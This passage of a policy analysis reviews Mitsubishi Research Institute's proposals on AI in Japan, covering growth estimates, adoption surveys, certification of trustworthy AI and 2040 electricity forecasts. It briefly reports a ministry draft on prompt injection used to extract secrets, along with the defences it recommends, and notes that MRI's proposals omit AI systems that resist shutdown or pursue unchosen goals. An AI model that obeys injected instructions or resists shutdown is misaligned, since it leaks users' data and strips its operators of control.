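More favorable estimates appear in *AI in Japan*, a set of policy proposals from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. It cites Daiwa's 16.2% and an estimate by Mizuho Research & Technologies that full use of AI could raise GDP by a cumulative 140 trillion yen. OpenAI presents the two as agreeing on a gain of about a sixth of the economy, but they measure different things. Mizuho's cumulative figure adds up the gains of several years. If it covered ten years, for example, the average gain would be 14 trillion yen a year, or a little over 2% of GDP. OpenAI also compares the cumulative 140 trillion yen with South Korea's annual GDP.

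The Japanese government has been more cautious. In a June 2026 growth-strategy paper, which Tamura and colleagues describe, it assumed that faster adoption of AI would add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in efficiency, the *A* of a production function. It based this figure on the difference between the OECD economists' middle and high cases for Japan.

MRI's figure is hard to use for either purpose because it leaves out half the economy, has no date and combines the effects of trustworthiness and working conditions. A government can't use it to estimate how much a particular policy would add to growth.

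### How use has changed since 2024

Japan started well behind other large economies in using generative AI. A survey for the 2024 white paper of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) found that 9.1% of people in Japan had ever used it, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China.

By 2026, estimates of AI use in Japan depended heavily on what a survey counted as use. クラウド Watch's *日本の生成AI活用、9割普及も効果は足踏み* (2026) reported on a PwC Japan survey under a headline that put adoption at about 90%, with results at a standstill. A few months earlier, Morikawa had found that only 22.3% of workers used AI. Because Tamura and colleagues count only firms that have built AI into their core work, their rate for 2024 is just 1.9%, the lowest in the G7.

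These figures can all be true because a company can buy AI accounts for its staff even if most employees rarely log in and its main processes stay the same. The uses that Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting lists from a government survey are mostly light ones, such as help with emails and documents, internal help desks and ideas for planning. They are closer to what MRI calls a sounding board than to what it calls supervised work.

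### Trust or weak results?

AI use nearly doubled in a year despite concerns about trustworthiness. People had always had other reasons for not using it, too. In *生成AIの進化と企業に求められる対応*, Tanabe (2025) of Daiwa attributed Japan's low use mainly to people not knowing how to use generative AI or seeing no need for it in their lives. Many also doubted that it was good enough yet for expert work, although Tanabe noted that the newest models already outperformed experts.

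Companies now seem to have more trouble getting results from generative AI than starting to use it. In an early 2026 survey that Tamura and colleagues cite, managers in Japan were more likely than those in the United States or Germany to expect generative AI to make work more efficient, but much less likely to expect it to improve products and services or help inexperienced employees. Nearly 13% expected no particular effect, compared with less than 10% in each of the other countries surveyed, including China. Japanese firms also spend little by G7 standards on reorganising work and training people, and they would still have to do both if AI became more accurate.

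But weak results can themselves be a trust problem. An October 2026 column in IT Leaders described frequent rework (手戻り) when companies use generative AI, along with lingering anxiety about the technology. If employees have to redo what AI produces, they will see the tool as unreliable and their manager will see a poor return on the investment.

Accuracy probably matters more now for letting people hand over more of their work to AI than for persuading them to try it. AI agents, which companies began to sell widely in 2025, can take on whole tasks, much as MRI imagined in 2024, but they save little time if someone has to check every step. If the work is easy to check, a firm can start delegating it now, provided it is willing to reorganise the job. MRI's argument for putting trustworthiness first is stronger in hospitals and other settings where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

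## What MRI asks of firms and government

MRI wants Japanese companies to use more AI, and it wants suppliers, users and outside bodies to check that the AI works properly. It also wants Japan to invest in energy-saving chips and smaller AI models. MRI published most of these proposals on 28 August 2024, in one release on trustworthy AI and another on electricity.

### Who should evaluate AI services

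Mitsubishi Research Institute argues that Japan won't get the 21 trillion yen of value added from better technology alone, because buyers also need a way to judge how trustworthy a service is. It calls for evaluation by the supplier, the company using the service and a third party, such as a certifier.

Suppliers, users and certifiers can each find different problems. Suppose a wholesaler buys an AI service to process orders. The supplier knows what data it trained the model on and can run thousands of tests before release, but it wants to make the sale and has never seen the wholesaler's orders. The wholesaler may discover that the service confuses two product codes, but it can't easily check what happens to its data on the supplier's servers. A certifier can inspect those servers and put competing services through the same tests, but its certificate covers only the version it examined,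 and suppliers update their models often.

MRI adds that certification must not overburden smaller companies. Much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. A 5 million yen audit would take 0.05% of annual sales at a company with sales of 10 billion yen, but 5% at one with sales of 100 million yen. MRI's release includes no proposal for lowering the burden.

ISMAP, Japan's security scheme for government cloud services, is one possible model. The Digital Agency's *我が国及び諸外国における生成AIに係る動向* (2026) explains that if a cloud company registers its AI development platform, the models it offers there don't need separate registration. A small developer can therefore benefit from a larger company's registration. But this covers only data security, and the cloud company must address risks specific to generative AI separately. Finished software services generally still need their own registration.

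### Japan's plan and guidelines

Japan's cabinet approved the AI Basic Plan in December 2025. The plan centres on "trustworthy AI" and aims to make Japan the world's easiest place to develop and use AI, as Tanabe of Daiwa explains in *人工知能基本計画が目指す信頼できるAI* (2026). MRI had made the same link between trust and AI use 16 months earlier.

MRI emphasises evaluation and certification, but the plan also relies on government purchasing. Ministries are to buy and use AI carefully, in the hope of making AI more trustworthy across society. A guideline from the same month instructs each ministry to name someone responsible for AI governance. It also includes a promise to clarify who is liable when AI causes harm, which may matter as much to a cautious buyer as a certificate.

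Some newer guidance is more technical. A draft from the communications ministry, which the Digital Agency summarises, deals with attackers who use hidden or misleading instructions to make an AI system reveal secrets. It recommends checking the system's inputs and outputs and limiting what connected databases will let it do. The economy ministry, 経済産業省 (2026), issued version 1.2 of its AI guidelines for business in March 2026. Two months later, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) called for a shift from debating how strict regulation should be to "designing trust".

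Tanabe lists the alignment of evaluation criteria among the unsolved issues, noting that the United States and the European Union have different priorities from Japan. If other countries don't recognize a Japanese certificate, an exporter may need several certificates, which small companies would find hardest to afford.

### Which risks MRI covers

The 2024 release on trustworthy AI covers accuracy, safety, security and accountability, and the electricity release adds power shortages and carbon emissions. In its September 2023 proposals on data infrastructure, MRI also warned about the misuse of personal data and about malicious data that deceives its users. The Science Council of Japan (日本学術会議) has a longer list, including fraud, manipulation of public opinion, copyright infringement, defamation and harm to the arts.

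None of MRI's releases or presentations on these proposals discusses loss of control over advanced AI, such as a system that resists shutdown or pursues goals its operators did not choose. Its proposals for evaluation concern ordinary business services, and a certificate that a service is accurate and keeps data safe would not show whether an advanced model would stop when instructed. In March 2026 MRI did propose that a ministry study group use science fiction to imagine life with technology in 2050, including the negative side.

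### The three proposals of August 2024

The Mitsubishi Research Institute release on trustworthy AI ends with three proposals:

1. Use large foreign AI models and earn money from applications.
2. Develop energy-saving, highly trustworthy AI in Japan.
3. Create conditions that encourage proper use of generative AI.

MRI sums up the first as becoming a "sharecropper who can earn" (稼げる小作人). A sharecropper farms someone else's land and gives the owner part of the crop. Here the land is a foreign company's foundation model, and the owner's share is the fee for using it. If a Japanese developer sells hospitals a record-keeping service for 100 yen per patient and pays the model's owner 20 yen, it keeps 80 yen for its other costs and profit.

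Those fees add to Japan's digital deficit, the amount by which its payments abroad for digital services exceed its receipts. MRI put the deficit at more than 6 trillion yen in 2024. But a bigger deficit isn't always a bad sign. If a carmaker spends 1 billion yen on foreign AI and exports 5 billion yen more cars as a result, the digital deficit grows but the country earns more overall.

Michitaka Tsuda, who led an economy ministry project on the deficit, sees it as a symptom of a structural problem in Japanese industry. In a 2025 lecture, *デジタル経済レポートの概要と現場に求められるアクション*, Tsuda argued that software now matters more than the hardware it runs on, citing the carmakers BYD and Tesla. His argument supports MRI's emphasis on applications, because it implies that a Japanese manufacturer could pay almost nothing for foreign AI and still lose its market.

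### Do foreign and domestic models conflict?

MRI expects large American companies to provide general-purpose AI and Japanese developers to build smaller models for particular industries and regions. A Japanese application could use a foreign model for difficult requests and a domestic one for routine or confidential work.

This depends on small specialised models being good enough. If the largest general models also do specialised work better, application companies will want to use them for everything. The first proposal could still succeed, but the second would have few customers. In a February 2025 presentation, *生成AIの電力消費拡大にどう対応すべきか*, MRI expects large foreign technology companies to gain influence in such a case, and warns that Japan's digital and energy deficits could both grow.

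Saving energy isn't a sufficient reason to develop small and medium-sized models in Japan, because a Japanese company can save electricity with a small American model. MRI's own examples of small models include Microsoft's Phi-3 as well as NTT's tsuzumi, and its medium-sized examples include Meta's LLaMa 2. The better arguments for domestic models are control over sensitive data, knowledge of Japanese industries and keeping more of the income in Japan.

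The two proposals would conflict most directly if the government required companies to use domestic models that were worse than foreign ones, or spent heavily on a general-purpose model to rival them. They would conflict much less if it supported models for fields where Japanese organisations have unusually good data.

### How the electricity model works

MRI estimates electricity use in the ICT sector, which here means data centres and communications networks, by dividing the amount of computing by the amount that each unit of electricity can do. If computing increases 100-fold and efficiency 20-fold, electricity use rises fivefold. MRI says most earlier studies extended past trends, whereas it estimated both computing and efficiency from their components.

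Mitsubishi Research Institute estimates that computing in Japan could exceed 100,000 times its 2020 level by 2040, as more people use generative AI and the models get larger. Training models takes a lot of the electricity today, but MRI expects answering requests to take most of it by 2040. It assumes that larger models need more computing for each answer. If a small model needs 1 unit, a medium one needs about 10, a large one such as GPT-4 needs about 100, and an ultra-large one, which MRI expected to appear later, would need about 1,000.

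The presentation gives these results for 2040, assuming that AI-specific chips improve slowly:

| Models used | Data-centre computing (2020 = 1) | Electricity with advanced packaging, TWh | Electricity with photonics as well, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-large for everything | Over 100,000 | 548 | 191 |
| Right-sized | About 8,000 | 170 | 62 |
| Small wherever possible | About 1,200 | 120 | 45 |

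A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. Advanced packaging joins several chips so that they work as one, and photonics replaces some electrical wiring with light. MRI's highest figure is about 27 times the sector's 2020 use, which implies that use was about 20 TWh.

According to MRI's release, combined measures can cut electricity demand to less than a tenth of the maximum. In this table, right-sized models and photonics cut it to 62 TWh (11% of the maximum). Getting below a tenth requires either using small models wherever possible, which brings demand to 8%, or faster progress in AI chips.

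### The assumptions that matter most

The computing saved by right-sized use depends heavily on how often people need the biggest models. In an illustrative mix, 5% of requests go to ultra-large models, 20% to large ones and 75% to small ones. Based on MRI's figures for relative computing needs, the average request then takes about 71 units of computing, a fourteenth of the 1,000 that an ultra-large model needs. The ultra-large models account for 70% of the total. If their share of requests doubled to 10% and the small models' share fell to 65%, computing would rise to about an eighth of the maximum.

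Chips matter even more. MRI expects efficiency to improve by up to 60,000 times between 2020 and 2040, but only about 600 times for work that doesn't suit AI-specific chips, so those chips account for a factor of 100. MRI calls their progress hard to predict and says their efficiency has recently been doubling or tripling every two years. Over 20 years, that would be an improvement of about 1,000 times if it doubled each time, or 59,000 times if it tripled.

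Even in MRI's highest scenario, efficiency has to improve about 4,000-fold on average for computing to grow more than 100,000-fold while electricity use grows only 27-fold. If efficiency improved only 1,000-fold, the sector would need more than 2,000 TWh, which exceeds MRI's highest estimate for the whole country.

The comparison between scenarios also appears to assume that people make the same number of requests whatever the price. Hitachi Research Institute points to the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and so increases its total use. Smaller models could have that effect. AI agents and models that reason at length also need more computing per task, whatever their size.

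History gives some reason to doubt the highest figures. 栗山, 田中 and colleagues (2024) note in *デジタル化の進展による電力消費量の変化と1.5℃目標実現への示唆* that earlier fears about data-centre electricity use did not come true because technology improved faster than data processing grew. They recommend preparing for both high and low outcomes. MRI's forecasts have also changed. In September 2023, it expected the communications industry to use about 73 TWh in 2040 without special measures, nine times its 2020 level. That implies only 8 TWh in 2020, so the 2023 and 2024 forecasts probably cover different activities.

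### How official forecasts compare

Official forecasts are closer to MRI's low scenarios. The national grid coordinator, OCCTO, expects new and expanded data centres to add 6.61 gigawatts to demand by the 2035 financial year, according to a Nikkei article quoted by the environmental group FoE Japan (2026). Running at full power all year, these centres would use 58 TWh. MRI's figures are for five years later and include existing data centres and networks, but 58 TWh is still far below its 548 TWh maximum.

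Forecasts of electricity demand for the whole country also differ, but much of the gap is unrelated to AI. The Japan Research Institute's *需要・供給力の各モデルケースを踏まえた概算バランスの算定結果について* (2025), a paper for OCCTO, uses cases of 900 and 1,100 TWh for Japan's demand in 2040. MRI's totals run from 1,257 to 1,808 TWh, and they still exceed 1,200 TWh without the ICT sector. Part of the gap arises because MRI's figures include all the electricity generated, while those in the OCCTO paper include only what leaves the power stations.

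FoE Japan thinks savings elsewhere could offset the growth in data centres. Using growth rates from SoftBank, it calculates that data centres would take 4.2% to 14% of Japan's electricity in 2040. Five of MRI's six scenarios put the ICT sector's share at about 4% to 14%, and the highest puts it at 30%. SoftBank's rates amount to 22-fold growth over 20 years, not far below MRI's maximum of 27-fold. FoE Japan gets a much smaller share than MRI's highest scenario largely because it starts from a lower level of use.

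### What MRI wants done about electricity

MRI recommends investing in photonics, where it considers Japan strong, and developing small models mainly for business customers. Its estimates suggest that Japan could avoid a serious electricity shortage. Demand exceeds the 1,500 TWh that MRI thinks the country could supply in 2040 only in the scenario with ultra-large models and no photonics. But that supply figure assumes heavier use of fossil-fuel power stations and the restart of more nuclear reactors, so staying under it wouldn't necessarily keep emissions low.

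Mitsubishi Research Institute also wants more data centres outside Tokyo and Osaka, close to renewable power. Japanese officials call the joint planning of power and data centres "watt-bit" coordination, and the cabinet included it in its February 2025 green transformation strategy. MRI gives the example of Takahama, a town with a nuclear power station, where a small data centre handles local and confidential data. Small data centres cost more per unit of computing, which is one reason operators prefer large ones. MRI expects this disadvantage to shrink as local demand grows, but it leaves open whether spreading data centres out would reduce the digital deficit.

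MRI says less about who should pay. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Data Centers and Electricity Demand*, finds that large American technology companies negotiate low energy prices and shift costs onto other electricity customers, and he considers ways to make the companies bear those costs. Doing that would support MRI's goal, because firms have more reason to choose a smaller model when the price of a large one includes its full electricity cost.

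### The vision for 2040

In May 2025, Mitsubishi Research Institute included AI in a broader plan for Japan. It expected Japan's economy to fall to fifth place in the world by 2040, and proposed using AI as a partner for each worker, raising digital self-sufficiency, and making public services much more efficient.

The self-sufficiency proposal shifts the emphasis of the 2024 plan from being a successful sharecropper, which means accepting dependence on foreign models, to reducing that dependence. MRI limits the conflict between these aims by calling for domestic digital industries only in particular fields and for investment concentrated where Japan is already strong. The release doesn't set a target for self-sufficiency, so it is hard to tell how much dependence MRI would accept.

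The proposal on public services covers medicine, care and infrastructure. Smaller local governments will probably need the most help. By the end of 2024, 87% of prefectures had introduced generative AI, compared with 30% of ordinary municipalities, according to the Digital Agency. Nearly half of the municipalities had no plans to introduce it. Local governments said they were unsure of the benefits, worried about accuracy and short of staff with digital skills.

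In the release on its February 2025 science-policy proposals, MRI mentions AI only in a footnote, as an example of the advanced technology that innovation need not start with (Mitsubishi Research Institute, 2025).

### Advice to large companies

In January 2025, MRI surveyed 1,000 employees involved in digital projects at companies with annual sales of at least 10 billion yen. MRI's *日本企業のDX推進状況調査結果【2025年度詳細版】を公表* (2025) puts the use of generative AI at work at 45.7%, up from 25.5% in the previous survey. The most common uses were summarising or translating text and finding information. The 45.7% figure is not comparable with the 14.6% in MRI's 2024 worker survey, because that survey included people at small companies and in jobs unrelated to digital projects.

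Companies that had changed how their business worked reported the results they expected, while those that had only digitised existing processes reported limited gains or none. MRI therefore advises companies to set specific targets, look for problems that cut across departments and develop leaders who can drive change. It also proposes a more far-reaching "AI first" approach, in which a company reviews everything it does, decides which work AI can do without people, and then designs its organisation and systems around that.

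The advice is sensible for companies that have bought AI tools and seen little benefit, but the survey doesn't prove that redesigning the business causes better results. Well-run companies may be better at both redesigning the business and getting results from AI. The respondents were judging projects they had worked on. MRI also published the survey with its software subsidiary and used the release to promote an event about the same approach, so it stands to gain if companies follow the advice.

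### Reception

There is little evidence of press interest in these proposals. クラウド Watch covered MRI's supply-chain service as a product. The July 2026 Nikkei article on data-centre electricity, as quoted by FoE Japan, used OCCTO's forecast rather than MRI's.

MRI has had more direct access to officials. It presented the electricity model to a study group on the economics of communications in February 2025, and the communications ministry published the slides. By then the cabinet had adopted watt-bit coordination, an idea MRI credits to Hiroshi Okamoto of TEPCO Power Grid.
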